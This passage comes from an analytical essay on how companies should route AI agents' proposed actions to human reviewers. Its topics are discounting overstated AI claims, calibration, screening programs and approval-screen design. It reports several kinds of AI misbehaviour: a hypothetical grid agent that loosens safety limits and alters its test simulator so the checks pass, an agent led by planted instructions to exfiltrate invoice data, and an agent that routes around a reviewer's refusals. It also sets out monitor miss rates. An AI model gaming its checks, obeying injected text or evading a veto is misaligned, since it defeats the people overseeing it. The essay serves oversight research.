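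Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same threshold for AI systems that revise themselves. In their main experiments, small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a short test. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. By the end, the models' scores on a reused test of 16 questions exceeded their accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, a program that improves a model's instructions automatically. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the gain measured with 16 test questions was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

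Shrinking the claimed gains removed most of the average overstatement in these experiments, but the corrected gain was still off by up to 8.5 points in individual settings because rival rewrites shared the same errors. Stricter rules for accepting rewrites didn't improve the final results. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions worked better and removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The experiments tested edits to instructions, not high-stakes actions, but they suggest that a discount is more reliable across many claims than for any single one.

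### Claims from a flawed objective

The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the system's objective. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a counterexample, a model that is accurate and well calibrated on past data. The treatment the model ranks best lies where there are few data, and its true benefit is zero. The entire predicted gain is an error, so keeping a fixed fraction of it would still overstate the benefit.

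Very large claims can also deserve larger discounts than moderate ones. Suppose the AI system's estimates usually have an error of $200,000, but one in twenty has an error of $5 million. The true values again have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $500,000.

| Claimed gain | Average true gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million | $836,000 |
| $1.5 million | $1.03 million |
| $2 million | $297,000 |
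| $3 million | $30,000 |

Above about $1.4 million, a larger claimed gain means the action is probably worth less, because the claim is more likely to come from a broken estimate than from an extraordinary opportunity. An engineer is therefore right to become more suspicious when the system claims $3 million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result. They treat the score a system optimises as the true value plus an independent error, and consider only actions that score above some threshold. If extreme errors are rare enough, raising the threshold raises the average true value of these actions without limit. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than on a bell curve, and the true values are not, actions that pass a very high threshold are on average no better than actions chosen without looking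 at the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that under some heavy-tailed errors the score can become negatively correlated with the goal.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two fairly small reward models, programs that learn from people's judgements to score a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, which suggests that extreme errors were rare. But their reassuring result assumes that errors are independent of true value, which they doubt is the case in practice. The search method matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that picking the best of a limited number of samples avoids the severe form of the problem for one class of heavy-tailed rewards.

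How much a system can really gain from a learned reward depends on how much people have told it about their preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a system trained on M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. They prove that the average true gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request, and K measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its original behaviour. Once K exceeds the term containing M, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling, although it can still raise the score. An earlier experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation continues.

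In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a large AI model in place of human judges and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The best true gain closely followed the square root of log M. If the two are proportional, 500 times as much data yields only about 40% more true gain. A claim from a system heavily optimised on little feedback therefore deserves a larger discount than the same claim from a system that has searched less.

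*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A reviewer would see a large claimed gain and passing tests for a change that could lead to a catastrophic blackout. Discounting the claimed gain by a fixed fraction would not give the right estimate here, because the true value is negative and the same flawed objective has led the agent to corrupt the evidence.

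Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed and flawed objective produces catastrophic results, though the same objective can be useful when the system's capabilities are limited. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. That is a strong assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike others, and they relax it only partly, by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value. The theorem is a reason to look for evidence that the system couldn't have influenced, but it doesn't show that every claim of a large gain is false.

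### How well AI systems know their own chances

Some AI systems attach a probability of success to their proposals. A system is calibrated if outcomes it rates as 80% likely happen 80% of the time. If the gains a system claims were calibrated, reviewers could accept them without discounting them.

Recent models' stated confidence comes closest to their accuracy when they answer questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found an average gap between the two of about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had the smallest gap. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested systems that gather evidence to answer questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, where its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but about 82% of those answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable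 5 was better calibrated.

A system with a small average gap can still be unreliable when it is most confident, which is when a reviewer is most likely to trust it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an average gap of 12 points for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. At the highest confidence, the gap was less than 1 point for GPT-5.2 but still 12 for Gemini.

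Agents that carry out long tasks overestimate themselves far more. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and then had the same models judge whether the finished work was correct:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
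| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An error of this size can change a decision. Suppose an action gains $400,000 if it works and loses $300,000 if it fails. At a 73% chance of success it gains $211,000 on average, but at 35% it loses $55,000. A reviewer who accepted the stated 73% would approve an action that should be stopped. The payoffs here are invented, and the percentages come from programming.

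Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, this lowered confidence in good and bad work about equally, and rescaling the original predictions gave better calibration. Rescaling corrects the average level of confidence but can't make a model better at telling good work from bad. When Kaddour and colleagues paired successful work with failed work, GPT-5.2 Codex gave the successful work more confidence only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is somewhat more favourable to stated confidence, treating it as useful for ranking cases but not as a probability until someone has recalibrated it.

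An AI system that chooses what to propose can suffer from both overconfidence and the optimizer's curse. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it did settle. A company deciding how far to discount its system's proposals should therefore use the system's record on proposals it selected itself, because its accuracy on ordinary questions may be much better.

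Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched the eventual results of its tasks in a simulated environment, and the average gap between confidence and results fell from 42 points to below 12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what an engineer deciding about one particular cut-off needs to know.

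### When a positive expected value isn't enough

Even a correctly discounted gain can be worth refusing if losses compound. For example, a bet that is equally likely to multiply a company's capital by 1.5 or 0.6 has an average multiplier of 1.05, so each round appears to earn 5%. But a win and a loss together multiply the capital by 0.9, and about half of the rounds are losses, so the long-run growth factor is √0.9, or about 0.95 per round. If many companies each played 100 rounds, a few enormous winners would raise the average capital to about 130 times the starting amount. The typical company would have about half a percent of its capital left, and only 14% of companies would be ahead.

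The bet increases the company's capital in the long run if it stakes less than half of that capital in each round, and reduces it if it stakes more than half. With a stake of a quarter, each round would multiply the company's total capital by 1.125 or 0.9, and long-run growth would be about 0.6% per round.

For moderate risks, a company can allow for compounding by subtracting the action's variance, divided by twice the company's capital, from the expected gain. The cut-off has a standard deviation of $500,000, so the deduction is $12,500 for a company with $10 million in capital and $1,250 for one with $100 million. Compounding therefore justifies an approval threshold slightly above zero, but not the cautious engineer's $200,000, unless the company is so small that one bad cut-off could take most of its capital.

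Ruin needs separate treatment because a company can't recover from it. If each of 100 actions has a 1% chance of ruining the company, the company has a 37% chance of surviving them all. The cost of ruin also includes everything the company would have earned afterwards. An action may seem to have a positive expected value only because the calculation omits those earnings.

Finally, many systems can make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 companies each carry out a cut-off worth $100,000 on average, with the usual standard deviation of $500,000. If the results are independent, the chance that the companies lose money overall is about 2%. If each pair of results has a correlation of 0.1, the chance rises to about 27%. Kaddour and colleagues found that models often shared errors in programming. Before any work began, their three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed in 87% of cases,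 but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

A shared mistake matters most to whoever bears the combined loss, such as an insurer, a payment network or a company that runs the same system at many sites. It doesn't make the cut-off riskier for a single company that could easily absorb its own loss. When risks are small, independent and don't compound, none of these arguments justifies refusing an action with positive expected value, and a reviewer who keeps refusing such actions gives up money for almost no protection.

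### Testing a veto

The company can test whether a veto was a conservative error by starting with the claimed gain and shrinking it, using only what a careful reviewer could have known in the time available. It can estimate w, the weight given to the claim, from its records. If past actions with claims $1 million higher turned out $200,000 better on average, w is about 0.2. This estimate is rough because the company never learns how the actions it vetoed would have turned out. If there are signs that the system has exploited a flaw in its objective, the formula doesn't apply, and the reviewer needs an estimate from evidence the system couldn't influence.

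The next step is to subtract an allowance for compounding, ruin and any shared losses that the company is responsible for. If the result is above zero, the action should have gone ahead and the veto was wrongful.

A wrongful veto is a conservative error only if the threshold caused it, as when an engineer valued the cut-off at $150,000 and refused it because it fell short of $200,000. If the engineer misread the logs and thought the cut-off would lose $50,000, the veto was a mistake of judgement. To tell the two apart, the company must have recorded the engineer's estimate before anyone knew the result.

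The next table applies the test to a company with $100 million in capital. True values have a standard deviation of $500,000, no action threatens ruin or shared losses, and the engineer knew the discounted gain when refusing. The allowance for compounding is at most about $1,000.

| Claimed gain | Error in the claim | Average value of such actions | Discounted gain | Verdict on a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
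| $1 million | $200,000 | $0 | $862,000 | Conservative error |
| $1.4 million | $1 million | $0 | $280,000 | Conservative error |
| $1.4 million | $1 million | −$300,000 | $40,000 | Conservative error, narrowly |
| $1 million | $1 million | −$300,000 | −$40,000 | Right veto |

The third verdict is fragile because the discounted gain would be zero if such actions lost $350,000 on average instead of $300,000, and few companies know their averages that precisely. Little is at stake in such a close case, so a company looking for conservative errors should start with vetoes like the first two, where the discounted gain is far above any reasonable allowance for risk.

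## Which actions go to a reviewer and what the reviewer sees

The AI system in the running example takes thousands of small steps a day, such as blocking addresses and restarting programs, and the engineer on duty can examine only a few of them. The company has to decide which proposals to send to the engineer, who can't veto the ones that never arrive. It also has to decide what the screen shows about each proposal, because the engineer is unlikely to veto the right ones if the screen leaves out what makes them dangerous.

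### When a review is worth its cost

A company should send an action for review when the review adds more value than it costs. The added value is the Δ of the off-switch game. For a reviewer who approves whenever the revised estimate is above zero, it equals

Δ = sφ(μ/s) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/s),

where μ is the average value of such actions and s, as before, measures how widely the reviewer's revised estimates spread around that average. The cost includes the reviewer's time, whatever the action loses by waiting, and the extra wait for every other request in the queue.

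The next table applies the formula to four kinds of action. All the figures are invented, and every action except the payment cut-off is new. The reviewer is as well informed as the careful engineer, with a reading error equal to the spread of outcomes.

| Action | Average value | Standard deviation | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase temporary files | $10 | $5 | Less than 1 cent |
| Buy extra servers | $100,000 | $50,000 | $24 |
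| Freeze a suspicious account | $500 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Disconnect the payment servers | $100,000 | $500,000 | $97,000 |

If a review costs $30 in all, the company should review account freezes and payment cut-offs and let the other two go ahead without review. Buying servers involves far more money than freezing an account, but the purchase is worth making about 98% of the time, so a reviewer would seldom change the decision.

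The formula can fail badly when the company's estimates leave out a rare disaster. Suppose one folder of temporary files in 10,000 holds the only copy of records worth $1 million. Erasing a folder without checking it then loses $100 on average, for a gain of $10. A bell curve fitted to a few hundred uneventful deletions would not reflect this risk, which is a good reason to keep some fixed rules as well.

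### Fixed rules

A fixed rule sends an action to a reviewer because of its type. Common rules cover irreversible actions, actions above a spending limit and actions outside the task the user set. These rules don't require estimating an action's value at the time, and an overconfident AI system can't avoid them by rating its own proposal highly.

People who work with AI agents are already more willing to allow some types of action than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of the 107, 98% were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other requests. About 69% were less willing to let it delete files, and 67% were less willing to approve requests that didn't fit the task. More than half (56%) said they would never give an agent full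 administrator rights. The survey measured what people said they would do, not what they did. The interviews suggest that context matters as much as the type of action, since practitioners would accept a permission in an isolated test environment and refuse the same one elsewhere.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar rules for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can read and search files without asking, and it can edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets the user review the changes. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to an automatic screening program.

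*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether ordinary users can write good rules for themselves. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that a language model passed to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

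| Who decides what needs approval | Requests per person | Actions beyond the task that people approved when asked | Actions beyond the task stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needs it | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A language model | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the actions beyond the task that they were asked about. After adjustment, the rules stopped about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than requiring approval for every action did. They also stopped about 15 points fewer than the language model did, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some later participants also went straight into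 the rules group instead of being randomly assigned.

The language model's routing was perfect by the experiment's standard, because it sent all seven actions that went beyond the task for review. People still approved almost half of them, and some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 88% of the participants who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but which could easily be useful. A rule about staying within the task protects the user's authority over the system, but it is only a rough guide to which actions have a negative expected value.

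### Uncertainty triggers and automatic screening

An uncertainty trigger sends an action to a person when the system, or a program checking it, isn't confident enough. Yan also built a program that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences so that a user's rules can apply to them. Under a "never" rule, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. The improvement was small because the program was confident about most of its mistakes, and only 3 of 120 tools fell below its confidence limit.

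A trigger based on confidence alone also ignores the stakes. Suppose a system is 95% sure of an action that gains $100,000 if right and loses $5 million if wrong. The action loses $155,000 on average, so it needs review despite the high confidence. A system that is only 60% sure which of two folders should hold a routine report can pick one without review.

The trigger for review can be missing evidence instead of the AI's stated confidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from and classifies each proposed action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. Of 120 forbidden actions, the monitor caught 107, missed 7 and classified 6 as unknown. Of 120 harmless ones, it wrongly flagged 5 and classified 2 as unknown. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person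 with a statement of what evidence is missing, but they haven't tested this. Under this proposal, a reviewer would have received 8 of the 240 actions.

The monitor was tested as an automatic gate that blocks both forbidden and unknown actions. In runs where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent, the gate reduced the share with an unauthorised result from 43% to 5% for one small language model and from 48% to 6% for another. Each agent completed 4 fewer harmless tasks out of 120. But when the monitor could see only part of the agent's activity, so many cases became unknown that the agent completed only 77% of its harmless tasks. Blocking uncertain actions therefore interferes little with harmless tasks only when the monitor's records are nearly complete.

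Anthropic uses automatic screening in place of most human approvals because users were accepting 93% of requests. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision on each action, and is set to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons through the case and can overrule the filter. The screening program receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

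| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but more than doubles the misses. The figures for dangerous actions come from only 52 real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The program brings in a person only after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic warns that the program doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

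### How routing creates time pressure

Any rule that sends actions to a person also sets that person's workload. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval screens, people using the most developed screen took a median of about 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, one reviewer can handle about 108 requests an hour.

In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and decision times vary at random, with many short and a few long. If λ requests arrive per hour, the average time from request to decision is 1/(108 − λ) hours. The last column of the table shows how often the engineer in the running example would still be waiting after three minutes.

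| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from request to decision | No decision after three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 50% | 1.1 minutes | 7% |
| 80 | 74% | 2.1 minutes | 25% |
| 100 | 93% | 7.5 minutes | 67% |

When the number of requests less than doubles, the average time becomes almost seven times as long. The delay comes from requests arriving in clusters, because a busy reviewer has no spare time to clear them. Real queues probably have longer delays than the model predicts, because the average decision takes longer than the median one if a few cases take minutes, and a break-in is likely to set off many requests at once.

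The queue also changes the decision rule, because each extra review delays the others. One more request an hour adds about one minute to the total wait for the others when there are already 54, and about 107 minutes when there are already 100. A review worth $100 may easily justify its cost on a quiet afternoon but be a mistake during an incident, when it delays the decision on the payment servers. The company can reduce this problem by doing the most valuable reviews first.

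The reviewer can also decide faster. To bring the average for 100 requests an hour back to 1.1 minutes, the reviewer would have to take 23 seconds per decision instead of 33. An organisation that routes too many actions to one person will get late decisions, hasty ones or both.

### Checks during a long task

An agent's task may have dozens of steps, none of which would justify a review by itself. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. In its first study, a common pattern among the eight participants was to check the result, trace any error back through the record, correct it and have the agent redo the later steps. Checking every step wastes the person's time, while checking only at the end means repeating a lot of work after an early mistake.

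As a much simplified example, suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, every step has a 5% chance of error, and a check takes 30 seconds. If a check finds an error, the agent repeats all the steps since the previous check. The task takes about 26 minutes on average with a check after every step, 17 with a check after every five steps, and 49 with a check only at the end. With an error rate of 1%, it is best to check about every ten steps, and leaving the check to the end takes only about 12% longer.

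Zhou and colleagues tested their own model with 48 people. Checks during the task reduced the average completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The gain would probably shrink as agents become more reliable. The model also minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. The agent can't reverse a payment to a thief or a disclosure of customers' data, so a reviewer has to check such steps before the agent takes them, even if the model schedules the check later.

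### Learning when to ask

In learned deferral, a system learns from feedback when to hand a decision to a reviewer. If it learned from the engineer's past approvals, it might infer that the engineer no longer wants to see a certain kind of request. Salerno and colleagues warn against this inference because repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline. About a third of the practitioners they surveyed said they had become less careful with requests over time.

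The Oversight Game gives the system a different source of feedback. The agent chooses whether to play (act) or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. Overman and Bayati deliberately give the person no way to stop an agent that plays, so the agent decides which actions go to the person.

Their first guarantee concerns an agent that stops asking. They split what each side can expect over the long run into a shared part S and a private part that the side's own choices can't affect:

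value to the agent = S + A  and  value to the person = S + P.

Here A depends only on the person's policy and P only on the agent's. Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation and is better off. The switch can't change A, so S must have risen. The person's value changes by the rise in S plus any change in P. The person therefore can't be worse off if P doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, a condition Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. This assumption rules out any separate benefit to the person from being asked, but an engineer might well benefit by learning about the network from the requests. They also prove a weaker version, in which a switch that gains the agent more than 2δ still benefits the person if the two sides' values never differ by more than δ.

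The second guarantee requires both sides to share the same reward, which penalizes each unsafe action and slightly penalizes asking and overseeing. If some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, one such pair does so with the least asking and overseeing. With that pair, neither side alone can reduce the asking and overseeing without making an unsafe action possible.

For this to work, the designer must be able to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. That is reasonable for opening a lock to a stranger, but whether the payment cut-off is a good action depends on where the intruder is, which nobody knows yet. The shared reward also has no term for the gain lost when the person stops a good action. A further theorem shows that if no single correction loses more than ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each later step relative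 to the one before it. With γ at 0.99 the limit is 100ε, so if one veto can forgo $1 million, the theorem only guarantees that the total loss is at most $100 million.

The test with software tools used 144 scenarios in which an assistant receives incomplete instructions, such as a request to give guests access to a smart lock without saying which guests or for how long. Overman and Bayati trained their two language models on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. The agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. The simulated human oversaw at 99.8% of the risky points and 2.7% of the safe ones. In the smart-lock scenario, completing the task scored 30 points and halting it scored 6, so the scoring discouraged stopping everything.

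These rates are impressive, but Overman and Bayati decided in advance which points were risky and set up the test so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe result. The test shows that two models can learn where the danger lies if review always works. In Yan's experiment, the requests reached people at the right moments, but people still approved many of them.

### What the approval screen shows

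Hossain and colleagues describe how an approval screen can hide a danger. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. When the agent asks permission to send the file, the tool and the recipient are on the user's approved list, and the file has an ordinary name. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

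Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about malicious requests. The basic screen gave a short description of the next action. A more detailed screen added specifics such as the exact file and recipient. The log screen also included the user's original instructions and a full chronological record of events. The linked screen had the same facts as the log screen, but showed their combined consequence in one place, with pointers to the events behind it. It didn't show whether the action was forbidden.

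The last two columns of the table come from applying the earlier formulas for discrimination and threshold to the approval rates for each screen.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | −0.35 |
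| Linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | −0.19 |

People with the more informative screens were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and more reluctant to approve. If the threshold had moved from −0.75 to −0.19 and discrimination had not improved, people would have approved about 33% of unsafe requests and 79% of legitimate ones. With the linked screen, they approved fewer unsafe requests and more legitimate ones than that. The thresholds are all negative, so people leaned towards approval even with the linked screen.

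The study was exploratory, since Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came with the added facts, and the effect of arranging the facts better is uncertain. Of the two screens with identical facts, the linked one lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

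Whether the linked screen is better than the basic one for a company depends on how common unsafe requests are. In the experiment, half of all requests were unsafe, and the linked screen prevented 37 unsafe approvals but caused 7 extra refusals of legitimate requests. If only 1% of requests were unsafe and the approval rates stayed the same, the linked screen would prevent about 31 unsafe approvals in every 10,000 requests and cause about 578 extra refusals. It would be worth using only if a wrongful approval did at least about 19 times as much harm as a wrongful veto. A leak of customer data easily does that much harm, but most wrongly approved purchases probably don't.

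The linked screen also takes twice as long to use as the basic one. At 100 requests an hour, the average time from request to decision in the simple queue is half a minute with the basic screen and 7.5 minutes with the linked one. A company that improves its screen may therefore have to send fewer actions to reviewers.

Putting a person behind an automatic filter doesn't necessarily make the system safer. Suppose people reviewed everything that Anthropic's fast filter flagged and approved requests at the rates for the linked screen. About 29% of dangerous actions would get through, compared with 17% for the two automatic stages. People would also refuse about 1.2% of all harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the automatic stages. This estimate is rough because it combines volunteers' decisions about one set of requests with a filter's performance on another. Trained engineers with more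 time might do much better.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

A screen can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the records an agent leaves of its work. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company and used an agent that looked up information on the web. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

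The second study compared three ways to summarise the record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

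In the final study, 12 participants had about five minutes to judge each answer, using either the ordinary record or a new screen that linked the requirements and assumptions to the evidence. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new screen and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When they spotted an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary record, though this difference is also uncertain. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence on a seven-point scale averaged 4.8 with the new screen and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

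Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the linked screen. This may be because their screen used a separate record of what the agent had done. The checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested followed the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly counted a requirement as met. Participants in the checklist study were also checking finished answers, whereas approving an action means judging something that hasn't happened yet. A faster screen could help an engineer who has three minutes to decide, but a green tick beside a false claim might do more harm than a slow search through the logs.

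### Spread, reversibility and the cost of refusing

For a high-variance action, a reviewer also needs to know how widely the outcomes could vary, whether anyone could undo the action, and what would happen if they refused it. None of the four screens in the approval experiment was designed to show these things, so a company can't learn from the results how best to present them.

The payment cut-off and the purchase of extra servers both have an expected gain of $100,000, so a screen that shows only this average hides how differently they could turn out. A more useful screen would add the cut-off's 42% chance of doing harm and the average size of a gain and of a loss. These numbers should come from the company's records, after the discount for overstated claims, because numbers taken straight from the AI system would make its errors look precise. Anthropic found that its screening program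 did worse at catching overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its tool use. An engineer may need some of that material, because the agent has seen logs that the engineer hasn't, but the screen can at least separate recorded facts from the agent's arguments.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests state whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. They base this on what practitioners said about their decisions and didn't test it. Labeling the payment server action just "reversible" would mislead, because reconnecting the servers doesn't bring back every customer.

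A screen can easily omit the harm a refusal would cause, because nothing visible happens after a refusal. The approval experiment measured refusals of legitimate requests, but the volunteers lost nothing by refusing. For the cut-off, the screen could show that if the reviewer refuses, the payment servers will stay connected and a proper check for the intruder will take another fifteen minutes. It should also make clear what the refusal covers. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. A veto doesn't bring about the default if the agent can still reach the same result another way.

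A company could test such a screen by giving two groups of reviewers the same requests and showing only one group the downside of refusing. If that group was better at telling which requests to approve and which to refuse, the company should add the information. If the group only approved more often, the information would improve the decisions of reviewers who refuse too much and worsen those of reviewers who already approve too readily, as the volunteers in the approval experiment did.

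## How a shortage of time changes judgement

In the earlier calculations, the hurried engineer differed from the careful one only in reading the logs less accurately. Haste may also make reviewers refuse more risks or take more of them, and accept an AI system's output more readily. Researchers have tested these possibilities mostly on students choosing between gambles and on people who screen luggage, solve puzzles or examine tissue samples. The results therefore apply only indirectly to engineers who approve the actions of AI agents.

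### How evidence builds up to a decision

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide. The model represents the evidence gathered so far as a point that starts midway between two boundaries, one for approval and one for veto, and moves with each new piece of evidence. If the action is good, the point drifts towards approval at an average speed v, which is higher when the evidence is clearer. Noise of size s also pushes the point back and forth. The person decides when the point reaches a boundary, and decides wrongly if noise has carried it to the wrong one.

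If each boundary lies at a distance a from the start, then

share of wrong decisions = 1/(1 + e^(2va/s²))  and  average decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the number inside it grows. In this model, a person in a hurry moves the boundaries closer and settles for less evidence. The next table shows what that does when s is 1.

| Evidence | Distance to each boundary | Average decision time | Wrong decisions |
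|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (v = 2) | 1 | 0.48 | 2% |
| Clear (v = 2) | 0.5 | 0.19 | 12% |
| Ordinary (v = 1) | 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Ordinary (v = 1) | 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| Weak (v = 0.5) | 1 | 0.92 | 27% |
| Weak (v = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 38% |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is four minutes, an engineer with ordinary evidence takes about three minutes with the wide boundaries and 55 seconds with the narrow ones. Halving the distance between the boundaries saves 70% of the time and slightly more than doubles the errors. That can be worthwhile when other requests are waiting and little is at stake, but it isn't for the payment servers.

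The table also shows why a company can't measure how much rushing harms decisions just by comparing its engineers' quick decisions with their slow ones. For any one kind of evidence, people make more errors when they have less time. But they decide faster and more accurately when the evidence is clear than when it is weak, so the quick decisions in a company's records may well look better than the slow ones.

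Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) avoided this problem with an experiment in which participants chose between two lotteries and paid for every second of thinking, at a randomly assigned rate. A choice counted as an error if it was inconsistent with the preferences revealed by the person's choices. In a simple comparison, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) found that longer decisions were less often correct, because people spend longer on hard choices. When they looked only at differences in time caused by the assigned rates, more time strongly reduced errors.

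People in a hurry can also look at less of the evidence. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how much of each image people uncovered in a simulated airport search. Under high time pressure, participants uncovered less of the images that contained no target, and they were more likely to miss a critical item even when they had an automated aid. Similarly, an engineer who skips half the logs can't make up for it by deciding more carefully about the other half.

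### How haste magnifies a lean

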